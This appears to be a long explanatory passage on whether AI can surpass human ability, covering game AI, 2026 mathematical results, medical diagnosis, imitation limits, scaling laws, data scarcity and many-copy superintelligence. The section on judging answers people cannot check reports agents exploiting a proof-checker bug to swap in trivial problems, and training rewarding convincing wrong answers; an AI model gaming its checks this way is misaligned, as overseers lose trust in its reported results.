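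If the human range is that narrow, one might expect AI to cross it quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* tests this against historical cases, and the group's later work adds more.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Good amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to best human | More than 30 years |
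| StarCraft | Beginner to best human | About 21 years |
| Diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| Jeopardy! | Lower-level champion to best human | 2 or 3 years |

The StarCraft figure comes from Korzekwa (2020), and the ImageNet figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The figure for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

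In board games, at least, AI spent decades being better than beginners and worse than champions. But that time is a poor measure of the gap in ability between them, because progress also depends on how many people are working on a problem and how fast their computers are. The computers of 2006 were far more powerful than those of 1957.

Board games may also be unusual in how widely human skill varies. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) suggests that the worst human chess players may be almost as bad as possible, since some hardly look one move ahead. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess. Human skill would then range from nearly the lowest possible level up to Magnus Carlsen's, and a machine would have to cross that whole range to pass the best humans.

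Yudkowsky's claim is about the design of brains. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) explains why AI need not cross the range of human intelligence quickly, even if human brains have similar designs. It compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's work might make a slow one fast. But an engineer whose home-made car has just reached the speed of the slowest rocket car may be centuries away from matching the fastest. Similarly, people may differ in intelligence largely because of harmful mutations, which damage a design that already works, while AI researchers have to produce the design.

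This argument weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion about speed but does not show that the range is wide. Recent general-purpose models fit his claim better than game programs do. In mathematics, they went from the Emerging level on Morris and colleagues' scale to settling problems that the best mathematicians had failed to settle in only about three years. AI Impacts says that its evidence does not show how far above people intelligence extends.

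### Four mathematical problems settled in 2026

| Problem | Years open | Result | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (1946) | 80 | False | OpenAI model |
| Jacobian conjecture (1939) | 87 | False in three or more dimensions | Anthropic's Fable |
| Local smoothing conjecture (1991) | 35 | True | OpenAI models |
| Riemann hypothesis (1859) | 167 | True | Anthropic's Claude |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points on a flat surface, that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a carefully scaled square grid gives more. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, so that for any fixed δ > 0 the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported that nine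 outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move each point in space according to polynomial formulas. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if such a map stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, work with Fable had produced a counterexample, a map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

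A wave can focus sharply at one moment, but Christopher Sogge conjectured that it must be smoother when averaged over a period of time, a property called local smoothing. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

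The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes more than 160 years of failed attempts to prove it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof made with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

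People's role differed from case to case. Alpöge steered the Riemann work closely. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in an easier setting, then directed it towards another where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what an AI can do alone. OpenAI, by contrast, credits its models with the unit distance and local smoothing results, and outside experts checked or studied the arguments afterwards.

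Judging a problem by how many years it stayed open exaggerates its difficulty. Few mathematicians spend whole careers on a single conjecture, and two of these four were false, so no effort to prove them could have succeeded. The famous successes are also a selected group. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts from a single batch and a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. A fair comparison with people would also have to count the problems the models failed to solve.

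### Better thinking or more search

An AI might solve a problem that people cannot because it has better ideas, or because it tries far more of them. Game programs help to separate these explanations because researchers can switch off the search, the part of the program that looks ahead through possible moves. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's neural network had 3,055 points on DeepMind's rating scale, well below the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Search added more than 2,000 points. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a chess network that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level but far below the best engines. In both games, machines got much of their superhuman strength by combining good judgement with more calculation than any person could manage.

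The Riemann proof looks like another case of this. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn it into readable mathematics ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". No person could have written out an argument that long, but blind search could not have found it either. With just two options at each of 17 million lines, there would be 2^17,000,000 possible proofs, a number with about five million digits. Something had to choose which few were worth exploring, and Alpöge made part of that choice.

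The Jacobian counterexample looks more like the product of insight, because it is short and, if Tao is right, brute force would probably have missed it. So does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to have a short proof. People could have come up with these ideas but had not. Both results suggest that the models sometimes produce better ideas than the experts who worked on the same problems, but not that they reason in ways people cannot follow.

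The balance between search and judgement matters for future progress because an AI that relied mainly on brute-force search would soon need impractical amounts of computing. Better judgement reduces the computing needed for every later search.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

Medicine has no complete set of rules and no proof checker. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study of an AI system called MAI-DxO, which the company published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%, even though the doctors could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

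In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, each case began with a short summary, and a language model acting as gatekeeper held the rest of the record. It released a finding only when the doctor or the AI asked for it, so neither could read the answer out of a complete file. MAI-DxO had one language model play five doctors, including one who chose tests, one who argued against the leading theory and one who watched the cost.

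The doctors were generalists, while the journal picks cases because they are rare or puzzling. In a hospital, a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist or ask colleagues, so the 36% is not the best doctors can do. A fairer test of superhuman ability would compare the AI with teams of relevant specialists. Published cases also have a known and usually interesting answer, whereas many real patients have nothing seriously wrong. An AI that expects rare diseases might order harmful tests for them. Finally, the simulation supplied findings in tidy form, so it did not test whether the AI could examine a frightened patient or notice a symptom nobody had recorded.

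The smaller gap on emergency cases, 33 percentage points instead of 47, is still large and may be closer to what happens in practice. But MAI-DxO can gain at most 17 more points on the hard cases, however intelligent it becomes.

### What makes a ceiling high or low

These tasks have very different ceilings, partly because some involve more to work out than others. Tinsley could master almost everything that matters in draughts, but chess has about 10^24 times as many positions. A larger problem leaves more for a better player to find, provided that the extra possibilities affect the result. Chess engines draw many of their games against each other, which suggests that beyond a certain level of play the extra possibilities often don't affect it.

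Luck and missing information also lower the ceiling on performance. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for a form of two-player poker. The strategy is so close to perfect that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show it could be beaten. It still loses many hands, because the opponent's cards are hidden and the deal is random. Diagnosis has a similar limit when two diseases produce the same symptoms and test results, at least until someone invents a test that tells them apart.

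Sometimes an apparent ceiling on machine performance comes only from the way researchers measure it. Studies of diabetic eye disease often grade an AI system against the combined opinion of several experts. A system that spotted damage they had all missed would lose marks for it, so its score could never show that it was better than the panel. To measure superhuman diagnosis, researchers need an independent standard, such as what later happened to the patient.

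How near AI gets to a ceiling depends largely on how easily it can check its answers. A chess engine can finish a game and get the result within seconds, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no human could read. Mathematics combines this quick feedback with an endless supply of harder problems and involves no luck, so of all these fields it probably has the most room for AI to surpass the best humans.

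## Whether learning from human data holds AI near human level

A chess engine can learn from the results of its own games, but a language model starts by learning from what people have written. That gives a reason to expect it to level off near the best humans:

1. Developers train the model to predict the next word in human text, over and over. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)
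2. It makes the smallest errors when it gives each possible next word the same probability that people do.
3. People write what they know and believe, mistakes included, so a perfect model would write as they do.
4. More text and more computing power bring the model closer to that point but cannot take it further.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved one version of this argument. Suppose k experts answer the same questions, with average scores R₁ to R_k, and a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as the experts do between them. Its average score is

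R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

If a model only imitates a group of experts, its average score is the average of theirs, so it can be at best as good as the best expert. This argument is valid, but it assumes that all the experts write about the same things, that the model gives each answer as often as they do, and that it is trained only to imitate them. Today's models need not meet any of these conditions.

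### Why predicting people can take more than human ability

Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The person who wrote the page chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that predicts text from left to right gets the product first, so it would have to factor that number to predict the primes, which is far harder. Scientific papers pose a similar problem, because researchers report what they measured, while a model would have to work out the result before it appears in the text.

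The training task therefore has no natural stopping point at human level, though a model may never learn to do the hardest parts of it. Being good at prediction also does not guarantee being good at other tasks. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that small, early language models were better than people at guessing the next word of a web page, but those models were bad at most other tasks.

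### How a model can beat all of its sources

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and filtered them by player rating to train three small models, one on games between players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. Each model learned to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without being given the rules.

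A setting called temperature controls how such a model turns its probabilities into a move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from.

Suppose that in some position players find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise pick at random among six mistakes, making each one 10% of the time. A model that copied these players exactly would also be right 40% of the time, but one that always played their most common move would be right every time, because their mistakes are split six ways. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where the right move made a large difference.

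The model limited to 1500, a rating that is only about average on Lichess, did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Voting cannot produce a plan that none of the voters understands, and it repeats any mistake that most of them make. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their experiment is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

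Models can gain more when their sources know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text written by simulated experts who were each right about only some of the facts of a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made unrelated errors, the model got more than 80% right. When the experts had specialities and wrote mainly about what they knew, the model could be accurate even though each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. Real writing is often like this. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model learns most of its law from lawyers.

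A model might also connect facts that no single person has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. He suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. A model that had read every medical journal could look for such links across all of them. This could take it far beyond any one reader, but only to conclusions that follow from what people have already written.

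### Learning from results instead of imitation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and changes so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely, whether or not a person would have chosen them.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest escape from human data. It started with only the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings, then repeated this cycle:

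1. For each position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training brings the network's first choices closer to the search's choices, and its forecasts closer to the real results.

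For each position, step 4 reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gave that move. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's settings small.) As Genewein and colleagues explain, each improved network gives the next search better guesses to start from, so the search gets more efficient and produces better moves to learn from.

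In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8, one of the best engines of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Its full training took about 44 million games. DeepMind had already compared imitation with self-play in its work on AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program that learned in much the same way. It trained one network on the games of strong human players and another of the same design by self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network was beating it within a day.

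Self-play works so well in board games because a computer can use the rules to score every game correctly and almost instantly. An AI that learned to design drugs in the same way would need millions of clinical trials, each lasting months or years. Simulated trials would be much quicker, but the AI would then learn to design drugs that work in the simulation, whether or not they work in patients.

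Language models now get similar training on mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can score their answers. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages of training have started to use more computing power than text prediction. The first step of the imitation argument therefore describes only part of how developers train the leading models.

Some researchers doubted that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that it made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the original models solved more of the problems when both had hundreds of tries. The training seemed to make good answers more frequent without creating new ones. Researchers at Nvidia then ran the training for longer and reported that the trained model could solve some problems the original never did, however many attempts it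 had.

Making good answers more frequent can be enough, especially for long tasks. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model chooses each step correctly half the time, it could in principle write the whole proof, but it would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts, too rarely for anyone to see. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it will find the proof 37% of the time.

### What each tenfold increase in computing power adds

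Most of a language model's general knowledge still comes from predicting text, and its errors at that task shrink in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, an average penalty that is larger when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
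- D is the number of tokens of training text.
- A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody's choice of words is fully predictable.

With their estimates of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, ten times as much computing power removes about 30% of the loss above E, if developers divide it well between a larger model and more text. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, so the improvements get smaller. If the loss above E starts at 100 units, it falls to 70, then 49, then 34.

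These returns diminish, but the formula shows no sudden drop in them at human level. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which would predict far better than any person.

Loss is not a direct measure of ability, either. On broad scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, models have gained roughly the same number of points from each tenfold increase in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. While these trends last, scores should rise by roughly the same amount each year. If spending stopped rising and the other two trends continued, each tenfold increase would take about a year and a half. Progress would then slow for economic reasons, regardless of how AI compared with people at that point.

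### Running out of text

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that a model and its training text should grow together, so training with ten times as much computing power should use about three times as much text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about as much computing power but much less text.

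The supply of text written by people is growing much more slowly than AI developers' demand for it, which is why people talk about a data wall. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected AI developers to have used all of it by some date between 2026 and 2032.

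A rough calculation gives a similar date, about 2028. The Chinese model Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. By Hoffmann's rule, training on 300 trillion would call for about 70 times as much computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year, so an increase of that size would take about three years.

Developers can get more from the supply of training data. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text up to four times with almost as much benefit as from new text. Developers could also use private documents, images and a great deal of video. A less certain option is synthetic data, which is text that AI systems write.

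Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 how training on synthetic data can degrade a language model. They trained a small model on human text, trained the next version on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Part of the cause is that rare facts drop out of the training data. If a fact appears in 1% of sentences, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained on that sample cannot recover it.

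In their experiment, they threw away most or all of the human text after the first round, which real developers would not do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the earlier data. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows without limit if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulates.

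For a model to improve, and not merely avoid collapse, someone has to select the better outputs to train it on. In 2023, Avi Singh and colleagues at DeepMind had a model write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, then trained it on the ones that gave the right answer or passed the tests. It improved more than it did from solutions written by people, though the gains faded after a few rounds. Genewein and colleagues think developers could do this on a large scale by letting a model think for longer, then training its successor to give the improved answers straight away. They expect the data wall to slow progress at most, if developers can produce good synthetic data as fast as they add computing power. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but less so where nobody can pick out the good answers.

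### The abstraction barrier

More data might not help if AI is limited by the concepts the data contains. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind report, calls this possibility the abstraction barrier. On this view, people formed concepts such as force and causality over thousands of years by observing the physical world and testing their ideas. A language model receives those concepts ready-made as words. It can recombine them very well, but it has no way to form fundamentally new ones.

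Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as now, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If that is right, AI's rapidly rising scores on human tests show how well it has mastered existing ideas, and its progress could slow sharply once it has to supply new ones. Testing those ideas by experiment would slow it further, though large groups of AIs might partly make up for this.

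Lerchner bases his case for a barrier on a paper about consciousness. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that physical processes only count as computation when an experiencing being divides them into meaningful symbols. Even if that is true, it doesn't obviously limit what a machine can discover. A program that used a law nobody had thought of to predict the results of new experiments would be just as useful even if a person had to give its symbols meaning.

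AlphaZero is a partial counterexample. It learned chess without any human examples, and Lisa Schut and colleagues found patterns in its play that do not appear in human games. They taught some of these patterns to four grandmasters, who then did better on related puzzles. Lerchner could reply that people had already done the hard part by turning chess into pieces, squares and rules.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a related argument without relying on consciousness. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction derives consequences from premises, induction finds general rules in many examples, and abduction invents new explanations. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences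 of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of proposing them. He suggests that models might learn to do so if they could also simulate the physical world.

People would also fail the test set by the pre-Newtonian thought experiment. No reader in 1650 could have worked out general relativity from the books of the time, and humanity needed more than 250 years and many experiments to get there. A comparison between an AI and one brilliant person should give the AI the knowledge that person started with.

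### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer version, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 is unreliable, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, so researchers have started training models from scratch on old texts.

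The results so far are poor. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a *Nature* report on them. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, and even the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it did not develop this further. Mostly it imitated the style of old physics writing without making sense of the evidence.

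These models are too weak for their failures to mean much. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
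| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900, which appears to be the basis of Machina Mirabilis, did no better than chance on the harder questions. A person who could not pass a school science exam would not discover relativity either. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which is unfair to models trained on older text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found that removing such questions from their tests roughly halved the performance gap between talkie and a modern model of the same design.

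Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn to program from a few examples, although its training texts came from before digital computers. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the correct decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its successes were about this simple. Models of the same kind improved slowly but steadily with size.

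Later knowledge also leaks into old text through modern introductions, library notes and wrong dates, so talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. And there is far too little old text. TypewriterLM had 54 billion tokens of training data, less than a six-hundredth of Qwen3's. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. A clean test of a model as strong as today's best is impossible with current methods, because people before 1911 did not write enough text to train one.

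*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test, in which researchers invent artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether AI can find them. Later discoveries could not leak into the training data, and data would be unlimited. 张 also describes a related experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different, incorrect law for each system. This supports Lerchner's view that good predictions do not require the right concepts, but the model was specialised for orbits and could not reason about physics or propose experiments.

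The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence about the strongest models. They rule out the simplest form of the imitation argument, in which a model can only repeat what people have already worked out. Mullainathan calls the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture real conceptual progress, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than just searching by brute force. But he adds that the disproof built on ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap.

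Learning from human data therefore seems unlikely to stop AI from forming new concepts altogether. Whether it stops AI from forming the rare concepts that reorganise a whole science has not been tested. Very few people have ever formed one, so an AI that never did could still be better than almost every working scientist.

### Judging answers that people cannot check

Reinforcement learning and selected synthetic data both need a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a fast, general way to do this above human level the evaluation problem. If human graders cannot distinguish a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the two get the same reward, and training reinforces whichever is easier to produce. The model then gets better at convincing people, but its real ability may not improve. Developers would have trouble noticing this, because a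 test needs an answer key that someone has to write.

Automatic judges can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents complained, tried to alert the organisers and finally boycotted, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Even in mathematics, which has the most dependable judge of any field, a single bug was enough to make training reward cheating instead of better proofs.

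People can sometimes judge work they could not have produced, just as a solution to a 3-SAT formula is easier to check than to find. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they had not read. They were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time after two AI models that had read the story argued for opposite answers. But the models could quote the story, and many hard questions have no text that settles them.

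A model may also surpass a poor teacher. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 did almost as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5. That was far better than its teacher but worse than GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. GPT-4 probably drew on knowledge it already had from human text. Nobody knows whether this would work for knowledge that no human has.

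Genewein and colleagues suggest two other kinds of test that could keep working above human level. AI systems could compete against each other, as chess engines do, or set each other problems. That gives plenty of feedback, but it is hard to design such tests to measure general intelligence and not just skill at the test. Developers could instead judge AI by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success would be convincing but feedback would be slow and rare.

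The problem is worst in fields such as government policy and business strategy. A government can follow only one economic plan at a time, the results take years, and nobody can observe what another plan would have done. Progress in these fields may depend on whether skills that AI learns from mathematics and programming carry over. If they do not, AI could far surpass people in fields where results can be checked quickly and reliably, while its policy advice remains close in quality to that of the best human advisers, whose writing it learned from.

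## Superintelligence from speed and large numbers of copies

Suppose that some limit in training did hold every AI at about the level of a gifted person. Developers could still run that AI faster than a brain and make a great many copies of it. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, and only the last of them needs a better mind:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
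- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any mind or organisation that exists now.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

A mind that worked a million times faster than a person's could do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour day. Speed has limits, though, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge doubted in 1993 that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. His objection is weaker for a mind that starts at human level, because people, unlike dogs, get further with more time by writing down what they have learned and building on it.

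### What software can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more computing power:

- An AI can take in and produce information very fast. Today's language models can read several books in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for one book of 100,000 words.
- More computing power can speed up an AI's thinking, either by getting through each step sooner or by following many lines of thought at once.
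- An AI can hold far more in its working memory than a person can, and models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- It can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause it or restore it from a backup.
- Copies can learn from each other's experience. Identical copies can even share the raw adjustments that training makes to their parameters.

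Exact copying may matter most for research. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written in the GPT-4 era, points out that human projects often wait for the one person who knows some part of the work. Training another human expert takes years, but the essay suggests that a team of AIs could copy the member who has the needed knowledge.

Shared learning is less certain. The online discussion *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* includes the objection that training a model on one task slightly worsens its performance on others. If so, developers couldn't merge a million copies, each trained on a different job, into one model of the same size with all their skills. The copies could still exchange notes, as people do.

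Fast communication might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form compact concepts partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. An AI without that limit might not need such concepts and so might never form them.

### How many copies there could be

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, the combined effect of better hardware, more investment and better algorithms (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down). If these trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^10. Developers who can run one copy of an AI today could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

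Even if investment stopped growing, the other two trends would cut the cost of a given AI task by about three quarters each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost roughly $244,000 in six years and $950 in ten.

Prices have recently fallen even faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. Competition between sellers explains some of these price cuts, so they may overstate how fast the underlying costs are falling.

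Starting with 1,000 copies of one AI, the three rates would give these numbers:

| Time | Fixed budget, costs fall 4-fold a year | Effective compute grows 10-fold a year | Fixed budget, prices fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 years | 64,000 | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| 5 years | 1 million | 100 million | 370 million |

The table assumes that the AI's ability stays the same and that all the extra computing goes into running copies. If developers kept switching to models that needed ten times as much computing each year, the middle column would stay at 1,000. Developers will also need some of the computing for training and simulations. In a contest such as cyber defence, many copies of an old model may be of little use against an attacker with a new one.

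Growth in investment is the trend least likely to last. If spending began at $500 billion a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, it would be about as large as today's world economy after six years. Spending could keep growing at that rate for that long only if AI itself made the economy grow enormously.

The 13-fold figure has a different weakness. It measures the price of reaching a given test score, and a small, cheap model may match a larger one on short science questions but do much worse on a week-long project.

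Extra chips are also easier to use for running more copies of a model than for running each copy faster. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer must move the model's parameters from memory to its processors. Beyond some point, this transfer takes most of the time, so adding processors hardly increases the speed.

### Work that has to happen in order

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what many processors can do together. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest equally, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

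1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is now known as Amdahl's law. Take a project that would occupy one AI for 100 days, where 5% of the work must happen in sequence:

| Copies | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 days | 6.9 |
| 100 | 6 days | 16.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 days and 8 seconds | just under 20 |

Adding a second million copies would save only four seconds. But if each copy thought ten times faster, the five days would shrink to half a day, as long as the AI spent that time thinking and not waiting for a physical experiment.

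Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI requires a system to finish a task in a tenth of the time that tens of thousands of experts would need. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of the task is sequential, 20,000 experts already work 19.98 times as fast as one, so adding copies that think at human speed would add almost no speed. To meet the requirement, the AI would have to think faster or find a method with fewer sequential steps.

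The law limits the total amount of work less than it limits speed. John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. If the sequential part stayed at five days, a million copies could spend the other 95 days doing a million times as much work as one copy. For instance, they might test a million possible drugs on a computer rather than test one drug a million times faster.

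Most real projects interleave sequential and parallel work. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, whenever an agent runs out of work, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready. However many agents there are, the task takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

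Better tools can reduce the number of research steps that have to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there were, they couldn't do it in ten minutes, because they have to make a change, test it and then decide what to change next. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that forecasters should estimate how fast it improves, instead of assuming that research can make use of any number of workers.

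### The costs of coordination and shared mistakes

Workers also have to tell each other what they are doing. A group of N workers has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten workers, about 500,000 for a thousand and about 500 billion for a million. Human organisations cope by having managers, who pass on only part of what they hear.

AIs could need fewer managers than people do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might talk to every employee. Trammell adds that new copies start with the same knowledge, can read each other's code and records without years of training, and presumably will not leave to found a rival company. He expects switching from human to AI researchers to bring a large but limited one-time improvement in coordination.

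Unfortunately, copies with the same knowledge also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N advisers each estimate some quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

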